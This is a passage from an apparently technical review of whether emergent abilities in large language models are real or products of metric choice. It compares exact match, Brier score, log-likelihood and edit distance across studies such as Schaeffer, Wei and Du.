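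The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues selected tasks because accuracy had jumped on them, and on a short test some jumps are partly noise. For example, Wei and colleagues reported a jump for LaMDA on the logical arguments task, which has only 32 questions, so each question is worth about three percentage points. A less noisy metric would shrink such jumps even if its curve had the same underlying shape.

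The rescoring also leaves part of the jump unexplained. Average accuracy rises suddenly only if many questions cross their cutoffs at nearly the same model size, and the gradual change in Brier score does not explain why they did.

### Jumps made on purpose

If changing the metric can remove a jump in scores, it should also be able to create one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with image models, using three types of network and three standard image datasets. In each case, they first confirmed that an ordinary metric improved smoothly with model size, then replaced it with a harsher one.

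Schaeffer and colleagues began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained a series of these on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and made the models larger by widening the layer that holds the compressed image. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the models grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a cutoff, and plotted it for cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004. On this metric, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the same models grew.

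The effect appeared only for particular cutoffs. Every model would count as reconstructing nearly all the images under a very lenient cutoff and none of them under a very strict one. For the effect to appear, the cutoff has to lie within the range of the models' errors, and the error on most images has to fall below it at a similar model size.

The scoring in the other two experiments imitates exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with model size. When they gave credit only if the model classified every image in a short sequence correctly, the score rose in a jump instead. The chart shows this jump for sequences of three images.

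Schaeffer and colleagues did the same with LeNet, an early type of image-recognition network, and the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The published chart uses groups of 6, 8 and 10 images, although the text describes groups of one to five. For example, if models of increasing size classify 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of single digits correctly, they would get all ten in a group right about 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the jump was clearer when they tested few model sizes.

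The metrics clearly caused the jumps in these experiments, since Schaeffer and colleagues built the metrics themselves and knew how the models performed without them. The experiments prove that a harsh metric can produce a curve like the published ones, but not that the published curves arose this way, because a sudden change in a model would produce the same shape. The MNIST case also suits the formula better than language does. Each digit in a group is a separate image, so the errors are close to independent, unlike those in a misaligned sum.

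### What Schaeffer and colleagues claimed

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title and abstract suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but they state that they are not claiming large language models cannot display such abilities.

They also softened their claim between versions of the paper. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and accepted that some abilities might appear abruptly because the underlying scaling law itself changes, as other researchers had proposed. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the direct rescoring covered only two arithmetic tasks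 and four multiple-choice tasks.

Press coverage reflected the stronger version. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He also predicts that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". None of the experiments tested that. (The article gives the number of metrics as 29, of which 25 showed no emergence, but the chart in the paper lists 39.)

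Among the limitations in the final version, Schaeffer and colleagues note that several models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were private, so nobody outside the companies could rescore their answers. They also note that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model. They knew of no study on whether human judgement of a model's answers itself has a threshold.

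### A separate test on programming tasks

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) looked for emergence in CodeGen1-Multi, a family of four code-writing models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The models had to fix bugs in Java code, translate Java into C#, and describe code changes in English. Each task had 100 test cases, and for the first two they tried several prompts.

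O'Brien and colleagues scored the fixes and translations by exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that takes the structure of the code into account. For the descriptions they used two variants of BLEU. They regard the BLEU family as continuous, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues call BLEU discontinuous and non-linear. The disagreement is partly about how BLEU is calculated. Standard BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four words. Most of the versions that O'Brien and colleagues used apply a smoothing step, which reduces this problem.

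They fitted a straight line to each curve's four scores and counted an average deviation from the line above 0.10 as emergence, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. No task deviated upward by that much. The only deviations above 0.10 came from a bug-fixing test with altered inputs, on which the largest model got worse because it wrote comments instead of code.

These results don't test whether emergence is an illusion, though O'Brien and colleagues take them as support for the view that it may be. Testing that view requires a jump under one metric that another metric could smooth out, and these results contain no such jump. Exact match was zero for every model on code translation, and it never exceeded one correct answer in 100 on the original bug-fixing test.

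O'Brien and colleagues' threshold would also have missed some very large jumps. If the four models' rates of correct fixes had been 0, 0, 0 and 60%, they would have been an average of only 0.07 from the best straight line, and the result would have counted as non-emergent. The models may have been too small to show such jumps in any case. O'Brien and colleagues note that most of the jumps reported by Wei and colleagues appeared in models with tens of billions of parameters or more, and their own largest model had 16.1 billion.

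## Which jumps remain under a continuous metric?

A year before Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA, Wei and colleagues tried other metrics on some of their own examples of emergence. They agreed that exact match can hide gradual progress, but on several tasks they still found a sudden change under metrics that should have smoothed it out. Later experiments produced similar results on exam questions and long addition.

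### Written answers in BIG-bench

Wei and colleagues took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and plotted the loss on the correct answer next to the usual score. Three tasks were multiple-choice, and three required the model to write its answer: arithmetic with modified rules, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and unscrambling words.

If the loss was flat wherever the score was flat, the small models were not improving at the task, but if the loss fell there, they were improving in a way that the score did not show. On all six tasks, the loss fell where the score was flat. On the three written tasks, models with up to about 27 billion parameters got nearly everything wrong, yet their loss on the correct answers fell with model size.

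So far, this supports the metric explanation. But the loss curves for the written tasks also had a bend, which Wei and colleagues call an "elbow", at the scale where the ability appeared, and the loss improved faster after it. The power law in Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation has no such bend, because each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by less than the one before (0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2 in the earlier worked example). The smooth decline that the derivation assumes therefore seems to be missing on these three tasks. Exact match may have exaggerated the change, but the models' probabilities also began to change faster at that scale.

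The elbow was judged by eye from a single family of 13 models. The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Between the 29-billion and 137-billion-parameter LaMDA models, the number of parameters grew about fivefold but training compute grew 24-fold, because Google trained the larger model on five times as much text. In a plot against parameters, some of the bend could therefore come from the extra text. Wei and colleagues mainly plot against compute, which avoids this problem.

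They separately scored three emergent written tasks with every metric that BIG-bench provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate how close an answer is to the reference. The jump appeared under every metric. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, periodic elements and IPA transliteration among the tasks that behave this way. If exact match alone explained the jumps, metrics that give partial credit should have shown gradual progress in the smaller models, as edit distance did for GPT-3's arithmetic.

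This check is weaker than it looks because BLEU and ROUGE give credit only for whole words. Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling on the grounds that word-level credit makes no sense for it, but the same problem affects numerical answers, which are also single words. If the target is 9724, an answer of 2724 scores zero on a metric based on shared words, just as it does on exact match. IPA transliteration is a better test because its answers run to several words, though Schaeffer and colleagues would object that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. The elbow in the loss is therefore better evidence than the agreement among the partial-credit metrics.

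### A threshold in pre-training loss

Du and colleagues ran a larger experiment with pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, on the horizontal axis, because they suspected that it tracks what a model has learned better than model size does. They trained 31 models from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Twenty-eight had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The other three, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and Du and colleagues tested them about every 43 billion tokens during training.

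They used 12 datasets, six in each language. On eight of them, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the pre-training loss had fallen to about 2.2:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.
- C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese.
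- GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that require a written answer.
- A Chinese translation of GSM8K.

The three large models all left the level of guessing at about the same loss, despite their different sizes.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the correct-choice probability and the Brier score to check whether the accuracy metric caused the flat stretch. The correct-choice probability stayed at chance until the same point as accuracy and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to the level a model reaches by giving every option a probability of 25%, which Du and colleagues do not count as progress.

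This is a serious difficulty for the metric explanation. The correct-choice probability has no cutoff, so if a model had slowly come to favour the right options, its average should have crept above 25%. A small test cannot explain the flat stretch on MMLU either. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of a score at chance is only about 0.4 percentage points. (For C-Eval, with 1,346 questions, it is about 1.2.)

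The change that remains under a continuous metric is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. A forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve would have had no warning of the rise, but the rise is not especially steep. The result therefore supports unpredictability more than sharpness, the two properties in the 2023 definition of emergence.

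The threshold also rests on less data than it may seem. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above guessing on the four datasets, so all the evidence from past the threshold comes from three training runs. The value of 2.2 is specific to this text and tokenizer, and Du and colleagues warn that losses of models trained on different texts are not directly comparable.

The word problems are weaker evidence than the exam questions because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match on the answer at the end of a written chain of reasoning.

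### Knowledge or option letters?

Even on MMLU, it is unclear which ability appears at the threshold. The usual prompt lists four options labelled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to each letter. A model may fail because it does not know the answer, or because it cannot connect the answer with its letter.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B. A small model might assign "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", yet assign the same probabilities to the answer letters regardless of which city each letter labels. Suppose it gives A 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10% on every question. Du and colleagues found that the correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so this model's average correct-choice probability is (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) ÷ 4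 = 25%. Replacing accuracy with this continuous metric does not reveal the model's preference for "Canberra", because both metrics use only the probabilities of the letters.

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, distinguishes this letter format from the cloze format, in which the evaluator scores the text of each answer separately. It describes the letter format as unnatural for a model that has only learned to predict the next token. It also reports that the developers of GPT-3 introduced the cloze format because the model performed much better with it.

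The better format changes as models improve. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, says OLMES supports comparing smaller base models, which need the cloze format, with larger ones, which can use letters. The OLMo team runs most multiple-choice tests in both formats and keeps the better result for each model. On MMLU they use only letters, because all the models they compare "strongly prefer" them.

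One would expect this if models learn to answer by letter at some point in training. A curve based only on letter answers would be flat for every model without that skill, whatever else the model knew. Using whichever of the letter and cloze formats gives the better score would remove that flat stretch, although the cloze format cannot properly handle options such as "none of the above".

Du and colleagues' results on RACE and MMLU suggest that format is not the whole explanation. RACE, a reading comprehension test, has multiple-choice exam questions and a prompt similar to MMLU's, but performance on it improved from the start. If the models answered RACE by letter too, they had learned to use letters well before the loss reached 2.2. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the article containing the answer, while MMLU requires broad knowledge.

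The other result is that GSM8K has the same threshold even though it has no option letters. This evidence is weaker because exact-match scoring provides a separate explanation for GSM8K's flat stretch. Two unrelated causes could also produce thresholds at similar loss values, particularly since the threshold is given only as "about 2.2".

A direct test would score the same checkpoints on MMLU in both formats, answer letters and answer text. If the probability of the correct answer's text rose above chance before the loss fell to 2.2, the threshold would be a result of the letter format. If it stayed at chance until then, the models would have lacked the knowledge, or at least the ability to apply it to an exam question.

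### One training run per size

Most scaling curves use a single trained model at each size. That model's abilities depend partly on its random seed, a number that determines its initial weights and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes experiments that repeated the same training with many seeds.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers with the digits in reverse order and had hints marking each digit's position. The researchers varied the models' width and depth and trained 200 models of each size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others mostly failing.

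The hypothetical example below shows how two clusters of training runs can make progress look sudden or smooth. Each run either succeeds or fails, and a failed run always scores 5%.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Score of a successful run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many seeds | 10% | 23% | 44% | 73% |
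| One team's models: two failures, two successes | 5% | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Another team's models: four successes | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A team that trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of getting only failures up to some size and only successes after it, which looks like emergence. It has a 4% chance of getting the straight line in the last row, and a 39% chance of getting a curve that drops at some point. Which of these results a team gets depends only on luck. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because the initial weights it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those for a large one.

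The Harvard researchers found both sharp jumps and gradual rises in their data. On a task of counting from one number to another, seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the straightest line, although both used the same data and training settings. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

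The one exception was that successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks went from two layers to three. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. There was a similar point at a width of two attention heads per layer (an attention head lets the model draw on earlier tokens). A real threshold therefore remains, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the threshold would probably look too high on a chart with one seed per size.

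The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with its continuous counterpart, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test sums. The clusters were less distinct on the counting task, where the failures formed a broad hump instead of a narrow peak.

This metric is continuous but far from linear. The researchers used the largest loss rather than the average because errors are rare, and averaging over all the digits would obscure them. A model that always got one digit in 40 wrong would score zero on exact match, but its per-token error rate would be only 2.5%, and it would be close to perfect under edit distance. The result therefore shows that the clusters remain under a continuous metric, but not how distinct they would be under a linear one.

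Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers instead used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. For the smaller model, they repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

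When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one still scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%, which the larger model already did consistently at 10%. The distribution of MMLU loss also had more than one peak at 10% (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of loss on the general training text had only one.

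Guessing on a four-option test would give 25%, so a model that scores near zero is not producing valid answers at all. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that had not. This confirms that learning the format can be abrupt, but Du and colleagues' models started at 25% and rose from there, which is a later stage. The Qwen models had also kept most of their original weights, so the experiment shows how models relearn a skill and may not show how they first acquire it.

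### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of how many reported jumps would remain under a continuous metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives a figure of 8% for BIG-bench's sharpest cases and credits it to Schaeffer and colleagues. This appears to be what is left after subtracting their 92%, the share of hand-labelled cases scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. But the other 8% jumped under different BIG-bench metrics, which does not show that they would jump under a continuous one.

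Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Gu and others that avoids several of the problems above. Gu's team mixed made-up biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how much the models learned from them. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred as the models grew. Both transitions appeared in the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), which is continuous and involves no option letters. The setting is artificial, but these results are more direct evidence of a jump in the probabilities than a benchmark score could be. The 2026 study of sparse attention patterns mentioned earlier provides similar evidence, since it found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token.

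The survey also describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve. This is a far larger sample than any other in the debate, but a leaderboard mixes models with different training data and architectures. If each family jumped at a different size, the average across families would still rise gradually. Sun and Wang also fitted smooth curves to the results, which tends to blur a step. Their result is good evidence that there is no single size at which these abilities appear across all models, but weak evidence about what happens within one family.

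### Three meanings of a real jump

When researchers say an ability really emerges suddenly, they may mean that the score jumps, that the model's probabilities jump, or that the model starts to work out its answers in a different way. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

Of the three claims, a jump in the score is the easiest to establish. It takes enough model sizes and test questions, and GPT-3's arithmetic score does jump under exact match. Such a jump can matter a great deal to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, but it implies nothing about the other two claims. Scores can also change abruptly without anything unusual in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports such a change in the words that one tiny model produced during training.

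Showing that a model's probabilities jump with scale requires a continuous metric and, given the Harvard experiments, several training runs at each size. The elbow in LaMDA's loss and the flat correct-choice curves on MMLU are evidence of such a jump, but neither comes with repeated runs. Even if a jump is well established, researchers still need to check what the model has learned, because the new skill may be answering multiple-choice questions by letter.

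A change in mechanism can occur without affecting the score. In another of the Harvard experiments, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. On sentences where the two rules agree, models following either one score about 100%. On "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

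With six layers, most runs scored 100% on such sentences and some scored 0%, so two models that get the same score on one test can be following different rules. But the researchers inferred the rules from the models' answers, not from their internal workings.

Direct evidence of a mechanism has to come from inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that seeks this evidence. One standard it describes is to identify the part of a network thought to produce a behaviour, then intervene on that part to test whether it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. To show that an ability arrived through a sudden change of mechanism, researchers would have to do this for models on both sides of the jump.

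Berti and colleagues apply a similar criterion, taken from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). They consider the case for emergence most convincing when a compact internal mechanism explains the ability, whatever the shape of the benchmark curve. They report that interpretability research has begun to supply such evidence for a few abilities, and that most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

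## Can a smooth metric mislead?

A continuous metric has no cutoff that could make gradual progress look like a jump, but it can still mislead readers about what a model can do. The score may improve although the model has learned nothing about the answers, and a smooth average may hide abrupt changes on individual examples. Edit distance and loss can also improve without the outputs becoming more useful.

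### Hedging and the Brier score

Du and colleagues object that the Brier score, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, can improve when a model merely becomes less confident. They compare two models whose answers don't depend on the question. One always puts all its probability on option A, and the other always gives each of four options 25%. If A, B, C and D are correct equally often, the first model has an expected Brier score of 1.5 and the second has a better score of 0.75.

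The table adds a model that hedges only partly and a model with some real knowledge.

| Probabilities on four options | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected accuracy | Mean correct-choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a random option | 1.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7 on a random option, 0.1 on each other | 1.02 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 on every option | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7 on an option that is right 40% of the time, 0.1 on each other | 0.84 | 40% | 34% |

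For a model without any knowledge of the answers, the score on a four-option test comes to

expected Brier score = 0.5 + sum of the squared probabilities

The sum of the squared probabilities is 1 when the model is certain and falls to its minimum of 0.25 when the model spreads its probability evenly. A model that is only guessing can improve its score from 1.5 to 0.75 by hedging this way, but no further. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing.

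The last row of the table shows a weakness in that rule. A model that is right 40% of the time clearly knows something, yet it scores 0.84, worse than the uniform guesser, because it is overconfident. If it gave its chosen option 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, it would score 0.72 with the same knowledge. A Brier score above 0.75 can therefore indicate ignorance but does not prove it. The mean correct-choice probability distinguishes the two cases here, since it is 25% for all three ignorant models and 34% for the fourth.

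The objection matters most for the LaMDA tasks, on which jumps in accuracy disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. Du and colleagues argue that only the largest LaMDA model did better than random guessing on these tasks, so the smooth improvement among the smaller ones was not progress. Their argument depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, because the smallest model's 0.25 on a task about Swahili and English proverbs would otherwise be implausibly good. Random guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five.

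For the two-option tasks, the guess has some support in the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the Brier score for a binary outcome as the squared error of a single probability, which is half the sum of the squared errors for both options. They give no similar description for tasks with more options.

If the guess is right, the rescoring no longer shows that the smaller LaMDA models were gradually acquiring the ability, since models that hedged more as they grew would produce the same curve. But the objection does not show that ability jumped either. Only one model scored above the level of guessing, and knowledge could have risen gradually or suddenly in models slightly smaller than that one. The objection also does not affect the narrower finding that the same outputs jump under accuracy and improve smoothly under the Brier score. Plotting the mean probability each LaMDA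 model gave the correct choice would better test what the smaller models knew.

### When right and wrong options improve together

Log-likelihood has a similar problem. On the six BIG-bench tasks discussed earlier, LaMDA's loss fell while its scores were flat. For the three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted the average log-probability of the wrong options. As the smaller models grew, the right and wrong options both became more likely. Their probabilities diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially. On these three tasks, the falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the small models were getting better at choosing the answer.

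It may seem impossible for both to become more likely when the probabilities of the listed options sum to 1. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model faces two options and gives 0.99 to one of them at random and 0.01 to the other. The average log-probability of the correct option is (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) ÷ 2 ≈ −2.31, and so is that of the wrong option. If the model's confidence drops to 0.6 against 0.4, both averages rise to −0.71. The loss has fallen by 1.6, but the mean probability of the correct option is still 50%. (The paper's text says at one point that both log-probabilities decrease, but a falling loss means that they increase.)

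This explanation also supports the objection about the Brier score. If larger LaMDA models hedge more, their Brier scores should improve with size even on questions they cannot answer.

Without rescaling, the probabilities of right and wrong options can rise together for another reason. A model asked to continue "The capital of Australia is" may learn that the name of an Australian city should follow. The raw probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" might then both rise from 0.001 to 0.1. The log-likelihood of the correct answer improves by 4.6, but the model still cannot tell which city is the capital.

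Du and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Xia and others in which a smooth metric seems to have been misleading. Xia's team measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that it fell smoothly for the correct options on almost all the BIG-bench tasks they examined. The perplexity of the incorrect options fell too, and the two diverged only at the end of training.

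A smooth metric can also get worse while the model gets better at choosing the right option. Suppose the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and that of "Sydney" from 0.1 to 0.01, because the model now often begins its answer with "the city of". The log-likelihood of the correct answer falls, but the correct-choice probability rises from 50% to 83%. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can choose the right option, or to forecast its accuracy, has to track the wrong options as well.

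The late separation in LaMDA is better evidence of a sudden change than a jump in accuracy would be, because the difference between two log-probabilities has no cutoff. But it comes from three tasks and one model family, and one of those tasks, logical arguments, has only 32 questions. A small early gap would also be hard to see on the chart, because the vertical axis covers the much larger change that the right and wrong options share. Plotting the gap directly would show whether it stayed at zero in the smaller models.

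### Averages can hide jumps

In the synthetic task described earlier, sudden drops in the loss on single tokens added up to a smooth curve. Similarly, a test could cover a very large number of skills, each of which a model learns in an instant, with the loss on that skill dropping from 1 to 0. The average loss is then the share of skills not yet learned. If the model learns half of the remaining skills with every tenfold increase in training, and learns them at evenly spaced points along that stretch of the logarithmic axis, the average falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125.

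These figures follow the same power law as the hypothetical model family whose loss halved with each tenfold increase in size, even though no skill in this example improves gradually. The smoothness of the average depends on how widely the learning times are spread and does not show how steep each change is.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by breaking down the loss in two ways. They first tracked each token's loss and grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times. This is not enough when a token depends on several skills. For example, getting the 2 right in 457 + 268 = 725 requires adding 5 and 6 and carrying a 1 from the last column. If the model learns these skills at different times, the token's loss curve combines the effects of both.

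They therefore also divided the loss by direction in parameter space. A model with nine million parameters is a point in a space of nine million dimensions, and training moves that point. Kangaslahti and colleagues picked a few dozen perpendicular directions, mainly those in which the loss curved most strongly at successive stages of training. For each token, they then calculated how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in each direction:

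change in loss ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) is a method for dividing the loss. It adds a correction for curvature and sums the changes over time, which gives a separate curve for each token in each direction. The researchers then grouped the tokens with similar curves.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by digit position, and tokens that required a carry made up no more than 51% of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97% of one group.

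Kangaslahti and colleagues then looked for "hidden breakthroughs", meaning groups whose sharpest bend came, on average, after the overall loss had levelled off at step 1,000 of 10,000. None of the groups based on ordinary loss met this definition, but 35.5% of the POLCA groups did. This result depended heavily on the choice of directions, since only 3.1% of groups met the definition when the directions were chosen at random.

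In a second model, with 40 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Averaging the loss over both kinds of phrase would cancel part of the change.

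The carrying result is good evidence that loss curves can hide a skill that people would recognise. It is less clear whether the hidden changes are jumps in ability. Every curve has a sharpest bend, however gentle, so the 35.5% figure measures when the bends occurred, not how sharp they were. A fall in one direction can also coincide with a rise in another, leaving almost unchanged the token's actual loss, which is what reflects the probability of the correct token. In Kangaslahti and colleagues' charts, the actual loss of these groups is much smoother than the curves for single directions.

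The evidence also comes from changes during the training of two very small models. Larger models would be harder to study this way, because finding the directions takes a lot of compute and the method needs frequent checkpoints.

The average loss itself sometimes changes abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with three random seeds. In every run, the loss dropped steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some of the model's attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to versions ending in "himself".

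Chen and colleagues checked whether accuracy-style scoring had caused these jumps. They replaced accuracy with the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence, and both still changed abruptly. When they penalised the attention pattern throughout training, the jump in grammar did not occur, which suggests that the pattern, or something closely tied to it, was necessary. They caution that such breakthroughs might vanish with a different architecture or optimiser settings.

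A steep drop in average loss is more informative than a smooth decline. It means that the loss on a large part of the data fell at about the same time, whereas a smooth decline can occur whether the model learns each skill gradually or abruptly.

### Close in tokens, far in meaning

Edit distance gives partial credit, but an answer with few wrong tokens can still be badly wrong, as 2724 was for 9724. Edit distance can even rank a less accurate answer above a more accurate one. For example, the sum 4512 + 5488 is 10000. If each digit is a token, an answer of 9999 is off by 1 but takes five edits to correct, as many as a blank answer, while an answer of 20000 is off by 10,000 and takes only one.

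The first answer is better for someone who wants a rough total, but a researcher studying how a model handles individual digits may find the number of edits more useful than the size of the numerical error.

Partial credit can also mislead when scoring text. Inserting "not" into "The patient is allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning with one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may need a dozen. Wei and colleagues rejected word-level partial credit for repeat copy logic, a BIG-bench task that tests whether a model can manipulate words in the prompt. An output that repeats a word twice instead of three times shares most of its words with the target, even though it doesn't follow the instruction.

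Edit distance can also improve through shortcuts. If a model answers a sum like 4237 + 5487 with four random digits, about 3.6 of them will be wrong on average. A model that gets the first and last digits right and guesses the middle two will get about 1.8 wrong. It can halve its errors this way without being able to carry from one column to the next, because the last digit never needs a carry and the leading digits of the two numbers often determine the first. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted GPT-3's edit distance by target length, not digit position, so their curves do not show how much of the improvement came from the easy digits.

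Where a model stops also affects its score. In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues note that extra and missing tokens add to the edit distance, and that they had no model of how often these occur. If a model gives the correct answer, 9724, and then writes three more tokens, its edit distance is 3 unless the evaluator trims the output, which is worse than the distance of 1 for the wrong answer 2724. A model that learned when to stop would improve its score without getting better at addition.

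### Loss on a supplied prefix

Log-likelihood measures the probability the model assigns to each token given the correct preceding tokens. When the model writes its own answer, it continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

This doesn't affect exact match under sampling, but it does affect partial credit. In the 9724 example, where the first digit was wrong 60% of the time and each later digit 10%, the average was 0.9 errors. Now suppose each later digit is wrong 80% of the time after a wrong first digit but still 10% of the time after a correct one. The average number of wrong digits rises to 2.16. The loss stays at 0.31 per token and exact match at 29%, because both depend only on what the model does after a correct beginning.

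The formula that converts loss into edit distance thus assumes that early mistakes do not cause later ones.

The gap can be much wider when a model must write out its reasoning before answering. Suppose an evaluator supplies a correct worked solution and measures the loss on the final number. A model that gives this number a probability of 0.98 has a loss of 0.02. Without the supplied solution, the same model might write a correct one, and so reach the right answer, in only about 10% of attempts. A falling loss on the final number might then show only that the model has become better at reading the result off a finished solution.

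Measuring the loss on the whole reference solution has the opposite flaw. Most problems have many correct solutions, so a model can get every answer right and still have a high loss because it gives the reference wording a very low probability.

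## Which metrics can be forecast from smaller models?

A metric that misleads about what a small model can do may still help predict what a larger one will do. Researchers test this by fitting a curve to the scores of small models, extending it to a larger model and comparing the prediction with that model's actual score. A smooth curve does not guarantee a good forecast, because it can bend beyond the range of the small models. A sharp rise in exact match can still be predictable from the per-token loss, as shown earlier.

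Some forecasts predict a model's score, such as 62% on a benchmark. Others predict only a ranking, such as which of two training datasets will produce the better model. Forecasts that are ten points too low for every dataset still rank the datasets correctly, while forecasts that are all within a point of the true score can misrank two datasets whose models differ by half a point.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

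Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked for the scoring step at which the relation between score and compute breaks down in multiple-choice tests. They used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), and estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For every question, they calculated how closely the score correlated with compute across each family's models, including versions saved during training. They did this for each metric in the chain described earlier, from log-likelihood to raw probability, correct-choice probability, and finally Brier score or accuracy.

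On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 under log-likelihood. Raw probability gives the same rank correlation because it puts the models in the same order. Rescaling the probability over the listed options cut the share to about 40%. The Brier score changed little, and accuracy lowered the correlations further. Across combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the metrics ranked in this order at least 82% of the time.

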